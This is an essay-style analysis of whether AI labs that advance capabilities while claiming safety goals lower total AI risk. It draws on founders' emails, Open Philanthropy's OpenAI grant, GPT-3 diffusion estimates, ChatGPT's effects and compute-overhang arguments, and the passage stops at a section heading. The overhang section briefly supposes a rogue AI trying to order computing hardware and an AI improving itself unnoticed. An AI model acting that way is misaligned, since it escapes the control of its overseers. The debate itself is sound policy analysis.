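# Do AI labs that pursue capabilities while claiming safety goals make AI safer?

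## What the question asks, and which labs it concerns

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) had founders who thought AI could do enormous harm. That worry motivated some of DeepMind's founders in 2010 and was a large part of the public case for OpenAI in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The usual argument is that someone will probably build powerful AI anyway, so careful people should be among the builders. Critics reply that a company that makes AI more powerful adds to the danger, whatever its motives. The two sides disagree about whether the existence of these companies raises or lowers the total risk from AI.

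Total risk covers every AI system, including those other companies build. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of humans losing control over AI, attackers using it to break into computers or spread disease, and severe economic upheaval. People who argue about these labs mostly have the first two in mind.

### Capabilities research, safety research and the frontier

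Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on risk. Safety research is work meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. A clear example of capabilities research is finding a way to halve the cost of training a language model, a system that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it. The saving pays for a bigger model, and nobody adopts the method to make the model better behaved. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement of the company's strategy, lists such efficiency gains under "capabilities".

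Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is harder to classify as safety or capabilities work. Human raters compare pairs of answers from a language model and mark the one they prefer. Engineers use those judgements to train a separate scoring model, which predicts what the raters would like, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. The adjusted model follows instructions more reliably, refuses more harmful requests, and is much easier to sell.

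People in the field have long disagreed over whether RLHF was "really" safety research. Anthropic argues that it was, because later safety methods grew out of it and more honest models are more helpful for safety research. Anthropic adds that developers have a reason to fund more of this work when they see it make a product more valuable. But the same commercial value also draws money into building larger models.

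The question is hard to answer partly because research counts as capabilities work by its effect and as safety work by its aim, so one project can be both. The number of safety papers a lab publishes is therefore weak evidence of its effect on total risk. Some work is close to pure safety research. Anthropic gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out which computations inside a model produce its behaviour.

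People disagree about whether the same lab should work on both capabilities and safety. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, described both views in a 2022 essay. People at the labs tend to see building AI and making it safe as complementary, like building aeroplanes and keeping them from crashing. Many others in AI safety find the combination as odd as oil companies and Greenpeace going to the same parties. They believe that nobody yet knows how to control a system far more intelligent than people, and that the best hope is to delay such a system until somebody does.

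The frontier is the most capable set of AI systems that exist at a given time. Anthropic's main stated reason for building models is the need to work at the frontier. The company expects many of the worst problems to appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers have to test how well a method works as models grow. Anthropic also expects that if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models will produce convincing evidence of the danger.

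These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for a safety-minded organisation to build its own, since outside researchers could in principle study someone else's. Anthropic answers that the work needs an institution that can handle large models, puts safety first, and has the practical knowledge to get new safety methods into real systems quickly. The company grants that this leaves it with "a difficult trade-off", because safety research may hasten the deployment of dangerous technology.

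A safety-branded lab is an organisation that advances AI capabilities and says safety is a main reason it exists. The term describes what a lab says about itself, not how it behaves.

### The labs

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research teams in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Hassabis has said that when such systems are close, it might be best to pause and analyse them in minute detail. Alexander speculates that the founders hoped to gather the field's talent in one place under safety-conscious leaders so that nobody would have to race. DeepMind only partly fits the definition, because it presented itself as a scientific venture at least as much as a safety one, and for most of its history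 it has belonged to a company with its own commercial reasons for wanting AI.

OpenAI announced its plans in December 2015, according to the timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during a legal fight with Elon Musk, one of its founders. It started as a nonprofit, and Sam Altman, now its chief executive, had proposed to Musk by email that the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company within the nonprofit, an early step in a series of changes to its legal form. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another founder, had explicitly linked safety to being at the frontier. He sent Musk and Greg Brockman a list of what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of what people can), and the first item was to have the best AI results each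 year.

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as a more safety-conscious alternative. Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and had helped develop its early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, as his host said in a public interview (The Singju Post, 2025). Anthropic also credits members of its founding team with the 2019 work on scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The founders had therefore done much to advance capabilities before they started Anthropic.

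Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence that June with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, formerly of Apple (Fortune, 2024). On its website, the company says it has one goal and one product and is free of short-term commercial pressure. It plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them. Gross, then its chief executive, left for Meta in 2025.

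Safe Superintelligence has raised more than $7 billion at a valuation of $32 billion without releasing any notable model or research paper, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Its investors include Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and the chip maker Nvidia. In July NVIDIA (2026) announced a new investment and a supply of chips that would increase the lab's computing power about tenfold. A month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) raised the prospect of a first product, but no launch had been reported by early December 2026. Outsiders therefore have nothing from the company to test, and nearly all the evidence about safety-branded labs comes from the other three.

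Judging those three requires other labs to compare them with. Meta is the clearest comparison, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that AI will be fine and that warnings of human extinction are "irresponsible", according to Astral Codex Ten. xAI, which Musk started in March 2023, now operates as SpaceXAI and makes the Grok models. It is a less clear comparison, because Musk helped to found OpenAI out of fear of what AI might do. Both companies are serious competitors, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, covered their new models alongside OpenAI's.

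The other comparison group is the main Chinese developers of open-weight models: DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). These companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the models. Some of the companies do safety work, but none gives safety as a main reason for existing. None is a clean control, because they differ from Anthropic and OpenAI in country, size and business as well as in what they say about safety.

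The question is more pressing in December 2026 than it was when the safety-branded labs were small. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first among public models. Two months earlier Karpf (2026), a critic of the company, observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it was winning the AI race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Yet Amodei now says that the industry must improve its models more slowly. OpenAI's leaders have moved in a similar direction. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on limits to the intelligence of their systems, with safeguards in place before each step up.

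### Three questions that people confuse

Someone who says that Anthropic or OpenAI "makes AI safer" may mean that its models are safer than its rivals'. Testers can check this, at least roughly, by giving every company's models the same tests and counting how often each one helps with a dangerous request or deceives its user. The speaker may instead be making the much larger claim that total risk is lower because the lab exists. Model tests can't settle this, because it requires a comparison with a world in which the lab never existed. An engineer deciding whether to join the lab, or a donor deciding whether to fund it, needs to know what difference their own help would make.

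Even if Anthropic's models are the safest on the market, another company's model could still cause a disaster, and Anthropic may have affected how soon that model was released and how much testing it had. If Anthropic's success persuaded investors to put more money into its rivals, or led one of them to release a model months early, Anthropic could have made the world more dangerous despite having the safest models. Conversely, a lab with ordinary models could lower total risk by publishing a safety method that every other lab adopted, or by giving legislators evidence they would otherwise have lacked.

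Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the idea behind Anthropic was that a company which built AI carefully could make the overall risk lower than if it had never existed, mainly because other developers would copy what it did. He concedes that although a leading lab has more influence over its rivals, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He and his critics therefore agree that the strategy has both benefits and harms, but disagree about how large each is. Amodei thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but testing his claim also requires estimating what the risk would have been without Anthropic.

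The engineer's decision is also a separate question, and it depends largely on replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the same work anyway. A researcher could think that founding OpenAI was a mistake and still sensibly join a safety team there, since OpenAI now exists whether or not that researcher takes the job. Another could believe that Anthropic has lowered the risk on balance and still refuse to help train its next model, because they expect that one more engineer would speed up the work without making it more careful.

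### What a counterfactual comparison involves

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the lab, grant or decision in question. Alexander's essay gives an example in which activists consider shaming the safety-minded labs into slowing down. The choice is between OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook (now Meta) building it in 2044. The slower world gains four years of safety research, but its builder cares less about using that research. Alexander says the dates are made up, and allows that if the real ones were 2030 and 2060, thirty extra years might transform the science of safety so much that even a sceptical company would pay attention. The same comparison can favour either side, depending on how long the delay is and how much worse the replacement would be.

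The answer also depends on what the lab is compared with. Without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, and its investors would have put their money elsewhere. If Anthropic existed but made no claims about safety, it would compete just as hard but would have no reputation for safety for its rivals to match. A lab could easily make AI safer than it would be in the second scenario but less safe than in the first.

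The labs are also not independent of one another. Former OpenAI staff helped found Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and Musk founded xAI after leaving OpenAI's board. Without OpenAI, these three labs might not exist, or might be quite different. But it is hard to identify much that would be different so far without Safe Superintelligence, which has released nothing.

The answer depends on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe, which nobody knows. Anthropic described three possibilities in 2023. If the problem is easy, the company wrote, its own choices matter less because a catastrophic safety failure is unlikely anyway. If the problem is hard but soluble, Anthropic's methods might help avert a disaster. If it is close to insoluble, the company sees its role as proving this and warning the world's institutions so that they can prevent the development of dangerous systems. In that case,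 a lab that had spent years advancing AI capabilities would also have shortened the time left to act on its warning.

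## The claim that the capabilities would have come anyway

On 25 May 2015, about half a year before OpenAI announced its plans, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the record of Musk's later lawsuit. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, and expected to attract many of the top fifty or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn start-up-style pay if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation.

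People still use this reasoning to defend labs that claim safety goals. It combines three claims: that somebody would have built powerful AI eventually, that they would have built it at about the same time, and that they would have been no more careful. In his email, Altman asserted only the first. He gave no date, and on carefulness he expressed only a preference for somebody other than Google to build it.

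Even if AI is inevitable, a lab can change when it arrives. Suppose another company would have built human-level AI in 2045 without OpenAI, but OpenAI's work brings the date forward to 2035. Altman would have been right that nobody could stop AI, but the world would still have ten fewer years to prepare. A lab's claim that its capabilities research does no harm because others would have done it holds only if they would have done it about as soon.

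Whether the lab does any good by taking another developer's place depends on how careful that developer would have been. If the other developer would have been just as fast and careful, the lab's models make no difference to total risk. If it would have been more reckless, the choice is between more years to prepare and a more careful builder, as in Alexander's example of OpenAI and Facebook.

In 2015 the obvious alternative to OpenAI was Google's DeepMind, some of whose founders also worried about safety. OpenAI's founders seem to have feared DeepMind's power more than its carelessness. In a February 2016 message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his concern that Demis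 Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they also worried about Musk's own wish for control. These concerns are serious reasons to want a second lab, but weak evidence that DeepMind would have taken less care over safety.

### Who would have done the work instead

Benjamin Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) was an early attack on the lab, but Hoffman accepted in a comment under the post that without OpenAI "the researchers would presumably just be doing AI research somewhere else". He was replying to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, who thought it nearly as plausible that one more well-intentioned group would help coordination as that it would harm it. Another commenter pointed out that Facebook's and Google's research groups were older than OpenAI, and that Microsoft's and Baidu's probably were too.

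The founders' emails support Hoffman's concession. In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what competitors were offering. Facebook's research group had made one member of the founding team a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year. Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI hoped to hire from Google, was earning $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. OpenAI was paying its founding team salaries of $275,000, which included a $100,000 raise given the day after the launch. These people could have worked on AI elsewhere, and some gave up a great deal of money to work at OpenAI.

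However, AI research done elsewhere might not have been the same research. Sutskever wrote that month that nobody could yet build AI because the field lacked key ideas, that top people produce such ideas, and that large computing clusters mattered less. If he was right, it matters who employs those people and whether their managers will back an unfashionable idea. DeepMind apparently thought the new lab mattered. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind planned to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI to try to kill it.

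A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's early funding. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, made a grant to OpenAI in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, was Open Philanthropy's main funder together with his wife, Cari Tuna. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". He had reviewed some of the messages from 2016 and discussed them with Karnofsky.

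Moskovitz is surely right about this, if only because OpenAI was already more than a year old when the grant came. He thinks that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so brought forward its 2019 fundraising and the creation of its for-profit company. He says the other early donors might instead have given more. He hopes the grant slowed the field down and is "quite skeptical" that it sped the field up. He has better access to the facts than most people, but he is judging his own grant.

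Even a lab that is certain to survive can move faster with more money. Suppose each large experiment has a 2% chance of producing a result impressive enough to attract the next big investor. A lab that can afford fifty experiments has about a 64% chance of at least one such result, and a lab that can afford sixty has about a 70% chance. On average, the extra money brings the breakthrough forward. The effect is smaller if other donors would have filled the gap. That was less certain than it seemed in 2015, when Musk promised to cover whatever others did not provide of a $1 billion commitment to OpenAI. In September 2017 he told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying.

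Gathering talent can have a similar effect, because researchers in one place can pursue a project that each would have struggled to get approved elsewhere. A public demonstration may matter more than either, since it can change what every other company decides to fund. Language models are the best case for checking how much these factors changed when capabilities arrived.

### How quickly others caught up with GPT-3

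OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. By February 2022, many other developers had announced models of similar or greater size. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) lists models from DeepMind, Google, a partnership of Microsoft and Nvidia, AI21 Labs in Israel, Naver in South Korea, and Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China. Few of these developers had any special interest in safety. The list makes it very likely that large language models would eventually have appeared without OpenAI.

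The list is weaker evidence about timing, because every model on it came after GPT-3 had shown what to build. Ben Cottier tried to separate the two questions in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022. He compared nine models, including GPT-3, and recorded when each was produced, how much computing it took, how many people worked on it and how well it performed. He called a model GPT-3-like if it learned by predicting text, used all of its weights at each step, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. He counted a model as a replication only if its developers trained a network of identical design from scratch and came within 2% of the original's scores on the same benchmarks. Most of the figures are estimates, given with ranges.

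DeepMind took seven months to produce Gopher, a better model than GPT-3. The first deliberate copy of GPT-3 that the study counts as successful, Meta's OPT-175B, came 23 months after the original. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to copy GPT-3 but did not succeed. Whether OPT-175B was a successful replication is open to doubt, and Cottier later wrote that he should probably flag this clearly in the post. If it was not, copying GPT-3 took even longer than 23 months.

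These delays partly reflect cost. Rethink Priorities estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. Failed runs and preliminary experiments brought the total to about $49 million. Meta spent about $1.7 million on its final run and about $6 million on the whole project, with a core team of 11 people compared with OpenAI's 25. By 2022, an organisation with about $10 million for computing could have copied GPT-3 with roughly four people who had a combined two years' experience of such work. With $2 million, only the top three to seven labs could have done it.

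For most would-be developers, the main obstacle was computing power, followed by expertise. This fits Christiano's 2017 argument, made under Hoffman's post, that access to OpenAI's published results would matter less in future than access to hardware and researchers. But DeepMind and Google already had the hardware, data and engineers. According to Rethink Priorities, they seemed to be held up by not knowing how useful models like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably a language model improves as it grows. They learned both from what OpenAI published. The study ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest factor in speeding up later models, ahead of donated computing and free software tools.

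Rethink Priorities also estimated that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the earlier research on scaling laws, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to discover either the laws or a model with GPT-3's capabilities, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months. This is one researcher's judgement about a counterfactual, and the width of the range is probably the most reliable part of it. The estimate suggests that OpenAI brought these discoveries forward by months, possibly by more than a year, but probably not by a decade.

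If OpenAI had never existed, the world would also have lacked GPT-2 and the years of work behind it, which suggests a longer delay than if OpenAI had only kept these results to itself. But OpenAI's researchers would have been at Google, DeepMind or Facebook, and might have persuaded one of those companies to make the same bet. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

Labs can also change the timing by choosing when to publish. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months after it could have been ready, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. Both labs seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model, and Rethink Priorities judges that both delays probably slowed the spread of such models significantly. A lab can hardly take credit for such delays and also claim that its decisions to publish made no difference.

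### ChatGPT and the chatbot that Anthropic held back

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. According to Fortune (2023), the launch reportedly set off a "code red" at Google, which saw a threat to its search engine. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. In early February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the test launch of a rival chatbot, Bard. *Playing catch up in A.I* (Alba and Love, 2023) reported that Google formed Google DeepMind through a merger in April to "significantly accelerate" progress.

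Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google had built before ChatGPT came out, so Google already had the capability. After ChatGPT came out, Google became willing to release that capability to the public and to reorganise its research around catching up. The merger matters especially for the argument in Altman's email, because it drew DeepMind, the lab that OpenAI had set out to beat, further into a commercial contest that OpenAI had just intensified. Google might have released a chatbot in 2023 anyway, but the speed of its response is hard to explain without ChatGPT.

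Forecasts moved sharply in the same period. Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, noted that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had recently expected superintelligence around 2043 and now expected it in 2031. That would leave researchers eight years to make AI safe instead of twenty. Alexander blamed OpenAI for the lost time but suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. The change in forecasts can't measure OpenAI's effect on the pace of progress, because some of it must reflect people learning that the technology was further along than they had thought, which they would have learned from any company's chatbot.

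In the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic was a year old and had about fifty employees. It trained the first version of Claude that spring and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, describes the chatbot as far more powerful than anything Dario Amodei had seen before, and says Amodei knew that releasing it could bring the company fame and fortune. On a 2026 podcast quoted by NDTV, Amodei again explained that Anthropic was "worried that it would kick off an arms race" and that it would not have enough time to build such systems safely. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had narrowed the gap between Claude and what the public could already use.

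Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is good evidence for replaceability over short periods. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and another company took it within months. If ChatGPT would have come out in November 2022 whatever Anthropic did, holding Claude back delayed the rush by about half a year. That delay was worth something, but it was a large sacrifice for a small company and would be hard to repeat many times.

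Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back is also evidence that one lab's choices can affect the pace of AI development. Amodei made it because he believed that a release would make other companies hurry, and Google's reaction to ChatGPT suggests he was right about how they would respond. Anyone who praises Anthropic for this should accept that launches by safety-branded labs, including Anthropic's own later ones, can speed up rivals.

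### What a lead of a few months can show

No lab has kept a large lead for long. In his 2023 essay, Alexander observed that Google, Facebook and Anthropic all had language models comparable to OpenAI's within a few months, and that small start-ups had matched its image generator just as quickly. In December 2025, Goldman (2025) reported an internal memo in which Altman declared a code red over Google's Gemini 3, three years after Google's own code red. By November 2026, Anthropic's best public model ranked above OpenAI's and Google's.

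Open-weight models have also been catching up with closed ones. Rethink Priorities was 90% confident that in November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3's release, there was still no clearly better model whose weights anyone could immediately download. The best open-weight models are now months rather than years behind the best closed ones.

These gaps are short, so if a leading lab closed tomorrow, its competitors would probably reach its current level within months. They have the staff, the computers and most of the knowledge. The gaps also limit what one lab acting alone can achieve by holding back a model. If an open-weight developer is four months behind, a dangerous ability that the leader keeps private could be available to anyone with suitable hardware four months later.

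We can't tell from the gaps how far along the competitors would be if the leader had never existed, because AI companies get help from a leader. They read its papers, hire its former staff, and point to its revenue when they ask investors for money.

A lab can bring dangerous AI forward by more than its lead over its competitors if it also speeds them up. Suppose that without a certain lab, the rest of the industry would reach some dangerous level of AI in ten years. If the lab stays six months ahead of the others and has no influence on them, it gets there in nine and a half years, so its existence brings the date forward by six months. Now suppose that its success draws enough money and talent into the field to make everyone else work 20% faster. The others reach the dangerous level in eight years and four months, and the lab, still six months ahead, in seven years and ten months. Its existence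 has now brought the date forward by 26 months, though an observer would still see a lead of only six months.

The 20% figure is invented, and nobody has a good measurement of the real one. The real figure matters most for the claim about timing, but comparing the scores of today's models can't reveal it. Episodes such as GPT-3 and ChatGPT are better evidence, because we can see what rivals were doing beforehand and how their plans changed afterward. In both cases, OpenAI seems to have reached the capability first and also changed what other companies chose to do.

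### Compute overhang

Some defenders accept that the labs' work speeds up progress today, but argue that this could make the most dangerous period longer. The argument depends on compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. If research slows while computers keep improving, unused potential builds up, which people in the field call a compute overhang. Once research picks up again, or somebody finds a better method, AI could advance very suddenly.

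Alexander offers a version of this argument in the same essay, as a guess at what people at OpenAI might be thinking. He imagines one AI with an IQ of 200, a little beyond the cleverest humans, and another with an IQ of 1000. People might be able to handle the weaker system, study how it goes wrong and even use it in safety research, but they might be helpless against the stronger one. On this view, the important thing is how much time passes between the two.

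Doing a lot of research now is supposed to lengthen that time. Researchers would find most of the easy improvements first, and further progress would then require more computers, which are slow to obtain and hard to hide. A company that has just spent $100 million on machines can't quickly find $1 billion for the next set, and a terrorist group or a rogue AI that tried to order them would probably attract attention. If researchers don't find the easy improvements first, the weaker AI might find them itself and become the stronger one before anybody noticed.

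Something like an overhang did build up after GPT-3. Two years later, the final training run for Meta's copy cost about a seventh as much as the original. Part of the saving came from better chips, which could be up to six times as efficient. Rethink Priorities also credits published research and free software with making replication technically easier. DeepMind found a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, which would have cut the cost of a GPT-3 equivalent by about two-thirds. A company that had waited those two years could therefore have made a large jump in capabilities for the price of GPT-3.

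But it would still have made that jump two years late. Waiting can make later progress faster, but it doesn't usually make the later stages arrive sooner than they would have otherwise. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on whether a month spent with nearly dangerous systems is worth several months before they exist. It could well be, since, as Alexander says, safety researchers in the 1970s would have learned very little about today's problems from industrial robot arms.

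The main objection is that speeding up certainly loses time now, and gains time later only if many people behave well. Alexander gives the example of a careful lab with a two-year lead, which plans to slow down just before dangerous systems appear. The lab has to get the lead, keep it, recognise when to slow down, and do so instead of using its advantage to sell products. Governments also have to respond sensibly. If any of this goes wrong, the world has given up the early years for nothing. Alexander doubted in 2023 that any lab had such a lead. The safety researchers he spoke to also said that existing models already gave them more than enough to study. One thought the case for speeding up had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

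Another weakness of the argument is that the supply of computers depends partly on AI research. Impressive models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips and data centres. Advancing research may use up the easy improvements but also add to the stock of hardware, so that the next good idea has more computing power behind it. Anyone who defends capabilities research as a way to prevent an overhang would have to show that the first effect is larger.

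OpenAI made a more modest public case in 2023, saying that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt, and that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems was the best way to learn how to manage them. Alexander replied that this reasoning supports releasing one system, then waiting until society and safety researchers have caught up before releasing another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch a chatbot the following February, and it was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

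A lab can't easily combine the overhang argument with the claim that its capabilities would have come anyway. If its research uses up easy improvements that would otherwise have come later, the lab has changed the timing of AI and needs to show that the change was for the better. If others would have made the same discoveries at about the same time, there would have been no overhang for the lab to prevent.

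## The wedge argument: some attention to safety can be widened later

A safety-branded lab that takes a rival's place does good only if it is more careful than that rival would have been. According to the wedge argument, a small difference is enough to start with, because people inside and outside a lab that gives safety some attention can later press it to give more.

When a lab says publicly that it cares about safety, people who worry about AI have a reason to work there, fund it or advise it. Few of them would do so for a company that called their worries nonsense. Over several years they gain standing with the lab's leaders and learn what it is building. When dangerous systems are close to being built, they can hold the lab to its public commitments, and so can journalists, legislators and customers. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), an essay friendly to OpenAI, makes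 a version of this argument. It praises OpenAI's charter for creating "tremendous pressure" from staff and the public.

Any of these steps can fail. The lab's promise has to be specific enough for people to tell when the lab breaks it. The influence over safety that people gain by joining or funding the lab has to outweigh how much they speed it up, since a good engineer or a large donation helps with both. The lab's leaders have to listen to them and tell them the truth. The critics have to recognise the danger in time and have some power to act on it, such as votes on a board, skills that the lab can't easily replace, or access to a regulator who will listen. They also have to be willing to use that power when they may lose their jobs for it.

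The lab gets the staff, the money and the good name at once, while the pressure comes years later, if it comes at all.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The most complete early example is Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, was to sit on OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. OpenAI could spend the money as it liked, and Open Philanthropy received no shares. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this broader grant.

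Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, though it thought supporting OpenAI would probably do some good anyway. It wanted to be close to one of the few companies trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) that were also advancing the field and employed top researchers. Its technical advisers thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and had close personal ties to Karnofsky.

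Open Philanthropy hoped that such a company would give safety researchers a good place to work and make worrying about AI more respectable. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research, work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He also wanted to push for serious analysis of the policy problems that advanced AI might cause.

Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant on a scenario in which transformative AI arrived within twenty years, because it thought its work on AI would matter most in that case. It thought OpenAI would then probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan well for events more than ten years away, and preferred to be able to react to whatever happened.

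The funder planned to ask later whether the partnership had changed anything concrete at OpenAI or in the funder's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the leading labs, and how far the two organisations' leaders still agreed about the risks. Before renewing the grant, it would consider whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk, or whether the funder's involvement was helping to make it one.

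### What came of the board seat

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would matter. Five years and eight months after the grant, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it is still one of the leading labs. This makes the board seat look more valuable in hindsight, but only if Karnofsky could use it to influence OpenAI.

No public account seems to identify a decision that OpenAI made differently because Karnofsky was on its board. Moskovitz later wrote in a discussion that it is hard to establish what difference any one director makes, and that he was unsure what he could legally share. He said in general terms that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to think about them. Another participant recalled hearing from a colleague of Karnofsky's that the board seat had led to good changes, but that a non-disclosure agreement kept them private.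 Outsiders cannot check this second-hand account.

Sarah Constantin, a commenter in the 2017 debate under Benjamin Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, had predicted this difficulty. She pointed out that a funder which backs the best organisations can show the public what they achieved, while one which backs organisations it hopes to influence will struggle to account for its spending, because the influence happens in private. Karnofsky may have achieved something, but the most expensive early test of the wedge argument produced almost no evidence about whether the argument is sound.

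One early change at OpenAI does fit the argument. At its launch, OpenAI said that AI should be spread as widely as possible, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous. By March 2017, OpenAI's website said that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when they raised safety concerns. A commenter on Hoffman's post gave much of the credit for OpenAI's retreat from openness to safety-minded staff, and some to Karnofsky. Karnofsky had only just joined the board, so the staff are the more likely cause. Secrecy also helps a lab stay ahead of its competitors, so the change is weak evidence that OpenAI would accept a safety measure that hurt it.

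Hoffman was also unimpressed by what OpenAI's leaders were saying. Elon Musk, then one of its chairmen, was still talking in public about democratising AI, while Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman were saying that they would not release anything dangerous. Hoffman called this strategic ambiguity. Critics can't hold a lab to its word if its leaders have promised opposite things, and Hoffman suggested that outsiders should distrust all of the lab's specific promises because they contradicted one another.

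Karnofsky has since said that faster progress in AI is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been a negative force, since he thought it took the risks more seriously than the company that would probably have existed in its place. That argument defends OpenAI's existence more than it defends the grant, which has to be judged by what the board seat achieved.

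### Credibility among machine-learning researchers

The wedge argument can also apply to a whole profession. In the 2017 debate, Jeffrey Ladish argued that whoever builds AGI needs to have taken safety research seriously, and that AI researchers respect people who make progress in machine learning. The best-known safety groups then were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on mathematical theory, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Ladish thought neither could produce anything as credible to a graduate student in the field as an advance in machine learning. Another commenter said MIRI often struggled to get people to consider ideas that they would have taken more seriously from Facebook or Google.

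Hoffman replied that it wasn't enough for researchers to treat "AI safety" as a prestigious phrase, because some of them would have to do the research. He could see how OpenAI would make the phrase more popular, but found it harder to see how the lab would lead to more real safety work.

The later history of RLHF partly supports Ladish. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on the method. Companies across the industry later used it to train their chatbots. They might well have ignored the same idea if a group with no record in machine learning had proposed it in a theoretical paper. But RLHF also had commercial value, so its spread shows only that companies will adopt a safety researcher's idea when it improves their products. It is little evidence that they would adopt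 one that made their products worse or delayed them.

Ladish's argument also gives safety researchers a reason to do capabilities research, since that work earns respect. In 2017 there were other ways to earn it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, had the profession's respect without running a company, and he was already warning about advanced AI. Sarah Constantin named him as somebody Open Philanthropy might have funded instead. But as costs rose, professors could no longer afford to train the largest models themselves.

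### The price of an endorsement

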